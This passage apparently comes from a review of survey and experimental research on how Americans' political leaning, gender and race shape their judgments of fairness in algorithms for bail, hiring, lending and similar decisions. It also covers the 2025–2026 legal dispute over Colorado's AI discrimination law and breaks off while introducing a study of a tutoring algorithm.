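Much larger surveys have compared politics with race and gender on other subjects. In September 2019, Pew asked 9,895 American adults about 30 political values, on subjects including guns, race, immigration and foreign policy. For each value, it compared the percentages of two groups who gave a particular answer. YubaNet's *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions* (2019), a news site's copy of the press release, has the average gaps:

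| Groups compared | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats, including people who lean towards either party | 39 |
| White and non-white adults | 17 |
| People who do and do not regularly attend religious services | 14 |
| College graduates and others | 10 |
| Younger and older adults | 10 |
| Men and women | 6 |

The party gap is more than twice the racial gap and more than six times the gender gap. Every row compares one whole group with another, so the problem of steps does not arise. The racial gap is not adjusted for party, nor the party gap for race, so overlap between race and party does not hide any of the difference either.

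The gaps fall in the same order as in the bail survey, but the racial gap is relatively larger, at about 44% of the party gap. In the bail survey, the same proportion of the two-step political gap would be about 0.2 points. Without political leaning in the model, the interval for white respondents ran from −0.31 to 0.16. That range includes a gap of 0.2 points only if white respondents gave the lower ratings, which is the opposite of what their slightly more conservative politics would suggest. Perhaps race matters less for opinions about bail algorithms than for political values in general, or perhaps the online sample was unusual.

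Pew's figures are only a rough guide to disagreement about algorithmic fairness. Party is not the same as political leaning, and Pew asked about issues on which the parties compete, such as gun laws, where party is likely to predict people's answers. Few politicians have told their supporters what to think about using juvenile records in a risk score, so there is less reason to expect such a wide gap.

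The party gap also became wider than the racial gap only fairly recently. Political Wire (2017) quotes an earlier Pew analysis of ten values, in which the average party gap grew from 15 points in 1994 to 36 points in 2017. In the 1990s it was about as wide as the gap between Black and white Americans, which averaged 14 points. If politics now divides people more than race does, this reflects a polarised period in one country and could change again.

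### What a single left–right scale leaves out

In its latest work on political values, published in June, Pew Research Center (2026) sorted Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about their values rather than by party. Some groups are overwhelmingly Republican or firmly Democratic, but several contain sizeable shares of both parties because their members hold a mix of views. The groups also vary considerably by age, race and ethnicity, so describing people's politics in more detail does not remove the overlap with demographics.

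Research on facial recognition shows why the mixture of outlooks on the American right could matter for opinions about algorithms. In 2019 and 2020, two samples of American Mechanical Turk workers (891 and 587 people) answered questions about the technology's risks and benefits and whether they supported it. They also completed scales measuring two outlooks common on the right. *Right-wing authoritarianism* is a preference for obedience to authority, tradition and harsh punishment. *Libertarianism* is a preference for individual liberty and limited government, measured by agreement with statements such as "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives."

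Authoritarianism and libertarianism had opposite associations with acceptance of facial recognition. With demographics and attitudes to science held constant, each standard deviation of authoritarianism was associated with 0.37 standard deviations more acceptance in the 2019 survey and 0.22 more in the 2020 survey. Each standard deviation of libertarianism was associated with 0.12 less in 2019 and 0.17 less in 2020. Someone one standard deviation above average on both in 2020 would therefore have had nearly average acceptance (0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05). This person would probably count as a conservative on a left–right scale, and their politics would appear to make no difference.

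A follow-up experiment in 2021 had 496 participants, about half of whom read that facial recognition makes more errors with racial minorities. Average acceptance was 2.49 on a five-point scale among those who read this and 2.94 among the rest. The experiment also measured social dominance orientation, the preference for some groups to rank above others. Higher scores predicted greater acceptance among people who had read about the errors but had no significant relation to acceptance among the rest. The difference between these two relationships was not itself significant, so the results do not establish that the message made this outlook matter, an inference Gelman and Stern warn against.

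Accepting a technology is different from judging it fair, and facial recognition raises worries about surveillance that a bail program may not. How a technology is used also seems to matter. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites a study in which authoritarianism was strongly related to support for AI in surveillance but only slightly to support for self-driving cars. It also cites other research in which conservatives were more sceptical of AI than liberals.

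Bail could plausibly divide conservatives in a similar way. Some may welcome a program that helps courts keep dangerous people in jail, while others may dislike the government using software to decide who goes free. If the bail survey included both groups, their ratings would partly cancel out, and the coefficient of 0.236 would understate how much people's political outlook matters. Respondents only placed themselves on the five-point scale, so the existing data don't distinguish the two groups.

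## Surveys that looked for gender and race differences

Men and women gave similar ratings in the bail survey, apart from a small difference over the use of race. Other researchers, using different questions, found clearer gender differences. One large American sample also showed a difference between Black and white respondents.

### Pierson's gender gap

In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) asked whether it matters that computer scientists are demographically unlike the public. If men and women disagree about fairness, a mostly male team may build programs that the population as a whole would not want.

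Her main question was about an education company whose program recommends courses to students. If the program takes gender into account, its recommendations become more accurate, meaning students are more likely to sign up for the courses. But it also becomes less likely to recommend science courses to women. Respondents rated their support for using gender from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more support.

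Pierson asked three groups this question. She reached 163 people through social media and email lists, and 573 through Google Consumer Surveys, where the sample was more representative but she could ask only this question. The third group was 87 students in two undergraduate computer science classes, who answered before and after a lecture on algorithmic fairness.

| Question | Sample | Men's average | Women's average | p-value |
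|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use gender to recommend courses? | Social media | 2.9 | 1.7 | < .001 |
| | Google | 3.0 | 2.5 | .004 |
| | Students, before class | 2.1 | 1.4 | .02 |
| | Students, after class | 2.5 | 1.6 | .02 |
| Reduce racial disparities at the expense of accuracy? | Social media | 3.9 | 5.0 | < .001 |
| | Students, before class | 4.4 | 5.3 | .04 |
| | Students, after class | 4.4 | 5.0 | .11 |

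Both men and women tended to oppose using gender, women more strongly. In the Google sample, 41% of men gave an answer of 4 or above, compared with 29% of women. The gap in that sample was only half a point on the answer scale, which Pierson suggests may be because some people hurried or misunderstood the question. Still, she found the difference in one sample and replicated it in two others, so it is better supported than most of the scattered demographic results in this field.

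The question about racial disparities described a program for predicting reoffending, with the same kind of disparity that ProPublica reported in COMPAS. In this scenario, removing the disparity would make the program less accurate, which could mean more crime or more low-risk people in jail. Women were roughly a point more willing than men to accept that tradeoff. Men were somewhat more in favor of using programs instead of judges, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Men and women agreed about whether companies should be able to keep their algorithms secret.

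Pierson did not ask about political leaning, so political differences could explain part of the gender gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Pew found a 12-percentage-point difference between men and women in support for the Republican Party. In a representative sample, that difference could produce a half-point gender gap only if Republicans and Democrats were 0.5 / 0.12 = 4.2 points apart on a scale that spans only six points. This calculation can't be done for the social media sample or the students, because nobody knows how the men and women in those groups differed politically.

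She could not test for racial differences at all, since her samples were not racially representative enough.

### What an hour of discussion changed

The students read ProPublica's *Machine Bias* before class and filled in the survey. Pierson then lectured for an hour, with time for questions and discussion, and the students filled it in again. Afterwards, 74% reported that at least one of their opinions had changed slightly, 17% significantly and 1% totally. The other 8% reported no change.

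The largest shift was towards using programs instead of judges in criminal justice. Men's average rose from 3.6 to 4.6 and women's from 2.8 to 3.9. Students came to believe that judges share algorithms' problems and also make worse and noisier predictions. They became less willing to let companies keep their algorithms secret. To Pierson's surprise, they also became more willing to let the course program use gender, possibly because the lecture had explained that a program can infer gender from correlated features even when gender isn't an input.

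The class did not reliably bring students into agreement. The gender gap over course recommendations rose from 0.7 points before class to 0.9 after, while the gap over racial disparities fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Students' answers about course recommendations also became more spread out. Their views on whether COMPAS was unfair hardly changed, although much of the lecture was about competing definitions of fairness. Pierson suggests that it may be easier to change people's minds about facts, such as whether algorithms predict better than judges, than about which definition of fairness is best.

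The experiment was small, with 22 women and 65 men, and had no comparison class that heard a different lecture. The students answered right after hearing from the person running the survey, who had presented transparency as something nearly all academics agree on, so some may have been repeating what they had just learned.

### Race and education across six kinds of decision

Albach (2021) looked for demographic differences across a much wider range of decisions in a master's thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, which also led to a conference paper (Albach and Wright, 2021). The thesis drew on surveys of 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged features for one kind of decision: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans or unemployment aid. The surveys covered 56 features in all, and workers also assessed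 each feature on the eight points from the 2018 survey, such as relevance and privacy.

Albach then checked whether nine demographic variables predicted the answers. The variables covered age, education, income, gender and several ethnic groups, but not politics. There were 504 possible links with fairness judgments (9 × 56) and 4,032 with the eight assessments (9 × 56 × 8). Only 21 of these 4,536 links were significant, five with fairness judgments and 16 with the assessments. Twenty involved race or ethnicity, one involved education, and none involved gender.

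Black respondents were more likely than others to accept the use of current charges in bail decisions, health history in allocating hospital resources, and income and employment in loan decisions. More educated respondents were more accepting of gender as a feature in loan decisions.

How much these 21 links mean depends on how Albach corrected for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 227 of 4,536 tests would come out significant by chance. Albach used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, but the chapter does not give the number. There are two obvious possibilities:

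- If the correction covered all 4,536 tests, there would be at most a 5% chance of even one false result. Chance could hardly produce 21.
- If it covered only the nine variables in each statistical model, the threshold would be 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056. Chance would then produce about 2.8 significant links with fairness judgments and 22.4 with the other assessments. Albach found 5 and 16, so there might be nothing to explain.

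Even the stricter correction may not be enough, because some of the groups were small. Albach calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*, drawing new samples at random from the existing respondents and refitting the model each time to see how much the results vary. The bail survey had only about 30 Black respondents. If all 30 happened to accept the use of current charges, they would be unanimous in every new sample too. The coefficient would be positive every time, and its interval would exclude zero however strict the correction was. If 90% of people accept a feature, a group of 30 that is no different from everyone else will be unanimous by chance about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

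That could be why all 21 links are positive and nearly all involve small ethnic groups. Albach's related explanation is that few respondents gave negative answers.

The lack of a significant gender difference is also limited evidence that none exists. Under the stricter correction, a coefficient has to be about 4.4 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of about twice, so the test could easily miss a moderate gender gap.

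### Winning and losing

The people in these surveys judged programs that would decide about somebody else. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave people a personal stake. They told Mechanical Turk workers about a new algorithm for awarding the site's "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID, supposedly so the algorithm could examine their record, and was told that they had passed or failed. The result was random, as the researchers explained at the end.

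Workers also saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. Half saw rates that were nearly the same for every group, and the other half saw very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The 579 workers in the analysis then rated the process on six questions, and the researchers averaged each worker's answers into a score from 1 to 7.

People who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair than those who passed (95% interval 0.82 to 1.26). Unequal error rates, which were clear evidence of bias against whole groups, lowered ratings by only 0.41 points (0.18 to 0.64). The effect of failing was about as large as the difference between very liberal and very conservative respondents in the bail survey, though the two studies asked about different things.

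Wang and colleagues found no significant overall effect of gender, race, age or education. Men's ratings were 0.21 points above women's (interval about −0.03 to 0.45), and Black respondents' ratings were 0.34 points above other people's (interval about −0.14 to 0.82). Both intervals include differences as large as the one between ordinary liberals and conservatives over bail. Wang and colleagues did not include political leaning in their models, so they could not compare its effect with those of gender and race.

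Failing lowered women's ratings by 0.56 points more than men's, and it lowered ratings from people without a bachelor's degree by 1.14 points more than ratings from people with a postgraduate education. Wang and colleagues tested 22 such interactions and found three that were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. They take the education result, the strongest of the three, to mean that education helps people think beyond their own interests. But better-educated workers may have cared less about a qualification for online piecework.

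There is less evidence from outside the United States. In a Dutch survey, Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020) found that age and education influenced how fair people thought AI was. According to the review by Starke and colleagues, gender did not, and few studies found any demographic effect. Attitudes to data seem to matter more directly. The same review reports that people who worried about how companies collect and use personal data considered automated decisions less fair, while people who felt able to protect their data online considered them fairer.

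### Accuracy against equal impact

The best recent evidence comes from *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025). The研究 recruited 1,975 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The sample included 250 Black respondents, compared with about 19 in the bail survey.

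Participants each made 12 choices between two programs for making decisions about loans, insurance or health care. The "equal treatment" program ignored characteristics such as race and gender and was more accurate overall, but it misclassified members of a disadvantaged group more often. The "equal impact" program closed this gap but was less accurate overall. The researchers randomly varied the disadvantaged group (women, people of colour or people with disabilities), the size of the gap and the loss of accuracy.

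People were willing to pay for equality up to a point. They chose the equal impact program 65% of the time when it was 5 percentage points less accurate, but only 39% of the time when it was 20 points less accurate. The groups differed as follows:

| Groups compared | How often each chose equal impact | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 66% and 33% | 3.9 |
| Women and men | 62% and 49% | 1.7 |
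| Black and white respondents | 66% and 54% | 1.7 |

The differences by party, gender and race are all significant, and the party gap is clearly the largest. Its odds ratio is about 2.3 times the one for gender, with an interval from roughly 1.6 to 3.1 if the two estimates are independent. The comparison with race gives almost the same result.

Mourali and colleagues fitted a separate model for each characteristic, so the gender and racial gaps are not adjusted for party. Party can account for only a small part of the gender gap. The parties are 33 points apart, so by the same Pew figure, party would contribute 0.12 × 33, or about 4 of the 13 points. But party would account for the entire racial gap if the balance between Democrats and Republicans were about 36 points further towards the Democrats among Black respondents than among white ones. That is quite plausible, given how heavily Black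 Americans vote Democratic.

In a second experiment, 594 people chose between loan programs described more concretely. In one version, the more accurate program wrongly turned down 25 of every 100 qualified women but only 5 of every 100 qualified men. This time, women were always the disadvantaged group. Women chose equal impact 60% of the time and men 36%, while Democrats chose it 66% of the time and Republicans 34%. The party gap was still larger than the gender gap, but not significantly, so political leaning is not always a better guide than gender to what people think is fair.

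### When the question names a loser

Gender differences show up most clearly when people have to weigh accuracy against harm to a particular group, as in the studies by Pierson and by Mourali and colleagues. Respondents to the bail survey and Albach's surveys judged whether it was fair to use a given feature, without being told who would lose by it, and their answers differed little or not at all by gender.

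Group interest is one possible reason for gender differences. The gender gap was 13 percentage points in the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues, where women were the disadvantaged group in about a third of the cases, and 24 points in the second, where they always were. The increase is not statistically significant, but *Algorithmic gender bias*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, supports the same explanation. In its experiment with 602 people, participants judged automated decisions less fair when the bias was against their own gender group. Men and women may agree when nobody is refused anything, even if the subject is gender. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* reports that men and women had very similar views about the gender mix image generators should show in occupations such as nurse and chief executive.

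Group interest can't be the whole explanation, though. Women in Pierson's surveys were also more willing than men to give up accuracy to protect Black defendants. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the biased algorithm made four times as many errors about women as about men, but women did not react to the bias more strongly than men. A better test would use data from the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues to compare the gender gap when women are at a disadvantage with the gap when people with disabilities are.

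Racial differences in perceived fairness may depend as much on the alternative to an algorithm as on the algorithm itself. In an American experiment on policing by Miller and Keiser (2020), which Starke and colleagues describe, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers. A survey about the algorithm alone would not detect this difference.

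## Algorithms that favour historically disadvantaged groups

An *affirmative algorithm* deliberately gives priority to members of historically disadvantaged groups. For example, a bail program might lower the risk scores of people from groups that the police arrest too readily, and a lending program might compensate for past discrimination in housing. Supporters argue that when society has treated groups unequally, a program that treats them all alike preserves the inequality. Opponents consider affirmative algorithms another form of discrimination. Americans have had a similar argument about affirmative action in jobs and universities, which earlier research found had more support among liberals, women and people of colour. Lima and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether opinions about affirmative algorithms divide along the same lines.

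### Four versions of one program

In the hiring experiment, 598 Americans judged the program that scored job applicants. In the bail experiment, another 595 judged one that used defendants' charges and criminal records to score their risk of reoffending within two years.

Both programs came in the same four versions: one was affirmative, one favoured historically privileged groups, one treated all groups alike, and one came with no information about groups. None of the descriptions named a group or used the word "affirmative", so participants had to decide for themselves whom the program was helping. They then rated the program's fairness and objectivity, and their trust in it and support for it, on seven-point scales.

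The table compares the average fairness rating of each version with that of the version that treated all groups alike.

| Version of the program | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| No information about groups | −0.67 | −1.14 |
| Affirmative | −1.22 | −1.99 |
| Favours the privileged | −2.11 | −2.24 |

In both experiments, people rated equal treatment as the fairest approach. They even thought it fairer to use a program they knew nothing about than one that helped disadvantaged groups. For hiring, they still rated helping disadvantaged groups as clearly fairer than favouring privileged ones. For bail, the two ratings differed by only a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance.

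Lima and colleagues suggest that people may accept giving an advantage to job applicants whom employers have held back, because hiring is a competition. Reoffending may seem more like an individual choice, which would make a defendant's group less of a reason for leniency. Releasing the wrong defendant can also harm a stranger, while interviewing the wrong applicant mostly wastes an employer's time.

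### Politics in hiring, race in bail

Political leaning changed how people reacted to the different hiring programs on all four ratings, but had no such effect in the bail experiment. Race had a significant interaction on all four ratings in the bail experiment and on none in the hiring experiment. Gender had no significant interaction in either experiment, although women were more supportive of affirmative action than men were in earlier research.

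These interactions were small beside the effect of the program itself. The researchers measured both with *partial eta squared*, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that remains unexplained:

partial η² = (variation due to the factor) / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

For fairness ratings in hiring, the type of program accounts for 19% of the variation (360 / (360 + 1,541)), and the interaction between program and political leaning accounts for about 2% (28 / (28 + 1,489)). Across all the ratings in both experiments, the type of program accounts for 14% to 24%, and the significant interactions for 2% to 3%. People's judgments therefore depend much more on what a program does than on who is judging it. But an interaction that accounts for little of the variation can still involve a sizeable gap between groups over one particular program.

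The paper's abstract describes the disagreement more sharply than its detailed results justify. According to the abstract, liberals rate affirmative algorithms as positively as ones that treat everyone alike, while conservatives rate them as negatively as discriminatory ones. We can check this by estimating the gap between two programs at any point on the political scale, which runs from −2 (conservative) to 2 (liberal):

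gap = average gap + (difference in slopes) × (political position − average position)

The slope is the change in a program's rating for each step towards the liberal end. In hiring, the average gap in fairness ratings between the affirmative and equal-treatment versions was −1.22, the slopes differed by 0.037, and the average participant was at about 0.54. The gap at the liberal end is therefore −1.22 + 0.037 × 1.46, or −1.16. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

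| Difference in rating, hiring programs | Liberal end | Conservative end |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: equal treatment minus affirmative | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Fairness: affirmative minus favouring the privileged | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Support: equal treatment minus affirmative | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Support: affirmative minus favouring the privileged | 1.9 | −0.3 |

The abstract is right that conservatives made almost no distinction between favouring the disadvantaged and favouring the privileged. But liberals rated the affirmative program less fair than equal treatment, by more than a point even at the liberal end (interval roughly 0.6 to 1.7). They differed from conservatives in thinking it much worse to favour the privileged than to favour the disadvantaged.

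Political leaning predicted both trust in the affirmative hiring program and support for it. Based on estimates derived from the published differences between slopes, support rose by about 0.27 points per step towards the liberal end (interval 0.08 to 0.47) and trust by about 0.19. Fairness ratings rose by only about 0.11 (interval −0.08 to 0.30), so the experiment did not establish that liberals thought the program fairer than conservatives did. The wording may explain this, since participants rated how fair the program was "for job candidates", and a liberal could think it a little unfair to some candidates but still worth having.

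The gap by race was larger for the affirmative bail program. Participants who were not white rated it 0.79 points fairer than white participants did (interval 0.23 to 1.35) and supported it 0.94 points more. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the other three bail programs. The abstract's claim that racial minorities rated affirmative programs as positively as equal treatment is again too strong. If about two-thirds of the bail participants were white, as in the two experiments together, the averages imply that white participants rated the affirmative program about 2.3 points less fair than equal treatment, and that other participants rated it about 1.4 points less fair.

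Comparing the two experiments directly gives only limited evidence that politics divides people more over hiring and race divides them more over bail. The political slope for support was about 0.24 higher in hiring than in bail, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.51. The racial gap in fairness ratings was about half a point wider in bail, but that interval also includes zero. The racial gap was clearly wider in bail only for trust and objectivity. Lima and colleagues think the contrast may arise because Americans talk about injustice in the courts mainly in terms of race, but about job discrimination in terms of gender and sexuality as well.

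In hiring, politics was also not clearly more important than race. Support for the affirmative program differed by about 0.55 points between participants two steps apart on the political scale, roughly the distance between somewhat conservative and somewhat liberal. The racial gap was 0.49 points, with an interval from −0.08 to 1.06. These estimates come from separate models, so neither accounts for the overlap between race and politics.

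Black participants made up 14% of the two samples together, which left only about 21 for each version of each program. The researchers therefore combined everyone who was not white into one group. Asian participants' average ratings of the affirmative programs were closer to Black participants' than to white participants', which partly supports combining them, but there were too few participants to be sure.

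### Who counts as disadvantaged

Lima and colleagues propose that people disagree about algorithms that favour historically disadvantaged groups because they disagree about whether those groups are at a disadvantage. Someone who thinks that no group is has little reason to want an algorithm that compensates for disadvantage. The proposal draws on a psychological theory that people judge an act as wrong when it resembles a standard pattern of someone harming a vulnerable victim. If so, people can share a moral rule and still disagree about who is vulnerable. Earlier research found that liberals see minorities as especially vulnerable, while conservatives see people as more equally vulnerable. This explanation is related to the idea that liberals and conservatives disagree over the individual and social causes of crime, but it concerns who has suffered harm rather than who is responsible for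 their actions.

To test this, the researchers asked participants, after rating the program, which groups came to mind as historically marginalised in their country. One researcher sorted the answers into categories. Across both experiments, 82% of participants named racial or ethnic minorities, 23% named women (or occasionally men), 16% people on low incomes and 13% sexual or gender minorities. Participants mentioned low-income groups twice as often in the bail experiment as in the hiring one (21% against 10%), and women or men half as often (15% against 31%).

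Liberals named more groups than conservatives. In hiring, each step towards the liberal end of the political scale multiplied the odds of naming racial minorities by 1.6, women or men by 1.5, and sexual or gender minorities by 2.1. For a non-white man who read the version with no information about groups and no other questions about hiring, the predicted chance of naming racial minorities rises from 43% at the conservative end to 83% at the liberal end. The bail results were similar.

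Low-income groups were an exception. The paper's text lists them among the groups that liberals named more often in hiring, but the regression shows almost no relation between political leaning and naming them in either experiment. Perhaps liberals and conservatives would disagree less about an algorithm that gave priority to poor applicants, but neither experiment included one.

The results for race also fit the proposed explanation. In the bail experiment, white participants had 0.55 times the odds of other participants of naming racial minorities, and were also less favourable to the affirmative program. In hiring, race predicted neither the naming of racial minorities nor ratings of the program.

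Gender fits this explanation less well. In the hiring experiment, people who were not men had about three times men's odds of naming women or men as a marginalised group, and three times the odds of naming sexual or gender minorities. If beliefs about who is disadvantaged drove the ratings, they should have rated the affirmative hiring program as fairer than men did, but their ratings were only 0.13 points higher, well within the range of chance. Similarly, liberals in the bail experiment named more groups but did not rate the affirmative bail program significantly higher.

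The researchers found that liberals named more groups and were more supportive of the affirmative hiring program, but did not test whether the individuals who named more groups were also more supportive. That comparison would be easy to make with the existing data. Even if it showed the expected link, the direction of cause would be uncertain, because people who had just rejected the program might be less inclined to list groups it could help. A short answer is also a rough measure of belief. Most people named racial minorities, but they could still disagree a great deal about how much disadvantage remains.

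### Telling people about past injustice

If the disagreement is partly about facts, information might reduce it. In both experiments, about a third of the participants first read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had long favoured some groups over others, and still did to some extent. In the bail experiment, reading them lowered ratings of how fair bail decisions are by about half a point. But it had no significant effect on ratings of the algorithms in either experiment, even the affirmative ones.

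For *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 716 Americans about a company whose hiring program gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Half of the participants first read about the history of racial discrimination in hiring. Everyone then rated, from −3 to 3, whether the program's results and process were fair, whether it treated applicants with respect, and whether they trusted it. Reading the history did not change the average ratings, because it raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

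The history made no difference to the average ratings, which were around −1.3 or −1.4. It did make a difference once the researchers separated the 372 white participants from the 344 others:

| Average rating | White, no history | White, history | Others, no history | Others, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair results | −1.32 | −1.59 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Fair process | −1.11 | −1.47 | −1.46 | −1.08 |
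| Respectful treatment | −1.34 | −1.57 | −1.35 | −1.04 |
| Trust | −1.27 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.29 |

White participants who read the history were more critical of the program, while other participants who read it were less critical. The two shifts differed by 0.66 points on the fairness of the results (interval about 0.22 to 1.10). The evidence that the groups reacted differently is stronger than the evidence for either shift alone. Among white participants, only the drop in the rating of the process is clearly different from zero.

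Lima and colleagues suggest that reading about the history of discrimination made people from minorities more tolerant of a biased program because it drew attention to biased human employers, which made the program look better by comparison. Similarly, women have been more supportive of hiring algorithms when the alternative was evaluation by men, and Miller and Keiser found something similar among Black respondents in their policing experiment. White participants, on the other hand, may have needed a reminder of discrimination that the others already had in mind. The history did not change participants' stated beliefs about racial injustice, so it probably worked as a reminder rather than as new information.

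Both explanations are guesses. The "others" were 127 Black participants, 123 Asian participants and 94 who were of mixed or another background or did not state their race. For most of them, the program as the researchers described it did not discriminate against their own group.

Political leaning may explain a small part of the white participants' shift. By chance, random assignment made the white participants who read the history about 0.3 steps more liberal than those who did not. In the affirmative-algorithm experiment on hiring, each step towards liberal lowered the fairness rating of the program that favoured the privileged by about 0.31 points. At that rate, the imbalance would explain about 0.09 of the 0.27-point fall in white participants' ratings of the results.

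Beliefs about racial injustice and unequal opportunity explained part of the differences between racial groups, but political leaning did not. People who believed more strongly that discrimination persists were more critical of the program. Because the model included both political leaning and these beliefs, political leaning could still contribute to the differences by shaping the beliefs.

### When ignoring race hurts minorities

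An algorithm sometimes has to consider race or gender merely to avoid overestimating the risk that a disadvantaged group poses, so describing it as giving priority to that group is only one way to present it. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested how people react to this argument. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants chose between two tools for deciding whom to release before trial, one that ignored race (or, for half of them, gender) and one that considered it.

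Without further information, 90% of participants preferred the race-blind tool, most of them strongly, and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. Another group first read a short argument from "some experts". In the version about race, the experts argued that the police often arrest Black men for minor offences for which they let white men go. Three prior arrests are therefore weaker evidence of danger for a Black man than for a white man, and a race-blind tool overestimates the Black man's risk. In the version about gender, they similarly argued that women are less likely than men to commit a violent crime after release.

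People who read the argument averaged close to zero for both race and gender on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other). This is far from the original 90%, but it is an even split, not general support for using race. Only about 60 people judged each tool with or without the argument, and the effect for gender was barely significant (p = .048). The researchers found shifts of similar size among 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, which makes the result more credible.

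A larger set of participants saw numbers instead of an argument. In these scenarios, the blind tool released half of the defendants in each group, while the tool that used race or gender released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants. Support for the second tool rose with that share. When the race-conscious tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind one, people judged it much as they did with no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people normally expect the use of race to hurt Black defendants, and that many want race-blind tools to prevent this rather than on principle.

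That inference is reasonable, but people may also have been partly persuaded that using race makes the tool more accurate, which is different from wanting to help a disadvantaged group. None of the numerical scenarios raised support for the race-conscious tool as much as the written argument did. One difference is that the written argument said ignoring race makes the tool misjudge people, while in the scenarios every extra release of a Black defendant came with one fewer release of a white defendant. When supporters of the race-conscious tool explained themselves, many mentioned better predictions, and almost none clearly said that they wanted more Black defendants released. Accuracy had a similar effect in an earlier survey of 100 Mechanical Turk workers that Nyarko and colleagues cite, in which 21% accepted the use of race in bail decisions, but 42% did so if it made the predictions more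 accurate.

This could also help explain why the affirmative bail program of Lima and colleagues was so unpopular. It was described as giving priority to some defendants over others with similar records, whereas according to the argument about arrests, similar records don't always mean the same thing. A program could make the same recommendations under either description. No experiment has yet compared the two descriptions, and it would be particularly useful to see whether conservatives respond to the argument about accuracy.

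Nyarko and colleagues asked participants about their political affiliation but did not report the results by party. In the 2018 survey of 200 workers, very liberal people changed their answers more than very conservative people did when a feature led to unequal errors. If the same is true of Nyarko and colleagues' participants, most of the shift may have come from liberals, and an argument that brings the average to neutral could widen the gap between liberals and conservatives.

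The researchers also asked participants which of two reasons for a blind tool was closer to their own view. One was that it is wrong to categorise people by race or gender, whatever the results. The other was that doing so could put Black or female defendants at a disadvantage. Only a quarter of those who had received no information chose the second reason. People who chose it changed their preferences more after reading the experts' argument than those who objected on principle, though both groups changed.

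American lawyers have similar terms for these two views. *Anticlassification* is the idea that the government should not sort people by race or gender, and *antisubordination* that it should not make disadvantaged groups worse off. Courts mostly follow anticlassification but have allowed exceptions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's complaint that COMPAS took account of his gender, because doing so made its predictions more accurate. The court did not decide whether using gender violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Nyarko and colleagues propose that officials build each tool both with and without race or gender as an input, and choose whichever version is better for the disadvantaged group. They acknowledge that the law on this is unclear.

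### The legal dispute in late 2026

Lima and colleagues note that affirmative algorithms like those in the experiments would probably be illegal in the United States, given recent court decisions against affirmative action in university admissions. The current dispute is about the weaker demand that companies guard against unequal outcomes, and it largely follows party lines. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025 President Trump, a Republican, claimed in an executive order that the law made companies "embed ideological bias within models", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, with the support of the Justice Department. Colorado's Democratic-led legislature replaced it in May, with a vote of 57 to 6 in the state House (PPC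 Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*). News From The States reports that the legislature repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives consumers rights and information when automated systems help make important decisions about them. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which companies may be deceiving consumers if they alter a system's output to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law as an example and argued that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, said it was false to suggest that obeying state AI laws could break the federal ban on deception. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October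 that enforcement was suspended and the lawsuit was continuing, with a hearing on the state's detailed rules due on 26 October.

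## Who should get a tutor, housing or medical care

Schools, hospitals and housing agencies often have less help to give than people need, and some use algorithms to decide who gets it. When Johnson and Zhang asked American parents about an algorithm for assigning tutors, liberals were more likely than conservatives to think it fair, but mainly when the alternative was to let parents request a tutor themselves. In the bail survey, by contrast, conservatives gave higher fairness ratings than liberals.

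### Four alternatives to a tutoring algorithm

NORC, an American research organisation, ran the survey in November 2021 on a panel it recruits by mail, by telephone and in person. The panel is *probability-based*, meaning NORC chooses whom to invite, whereas people sign themselves up for sites like Mechanical Turk. The panel therefore represents conservatives and people with less education better than such sites do. Of the 5,606 respondents, 4,378 were current or former parents of schoolchildren, and the main results are about them.

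The parents read about a school district where many students had fallen behind during the COVID-19 pandemic. The district could afford tutors for only 15% of them. It was considering a model that would analyse ten years of student records, including test scores, grades, attendance and family financial need, to learn what predicts failing ninth grade. Counsellors would then assign tutors to the students with the highest predicted risk.

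Johnson and Zhang randomly assigned each parent to one of four descriptions of how the district had been choosing students until then:

- Counsellors used their judgment and personal knowledge of the students.
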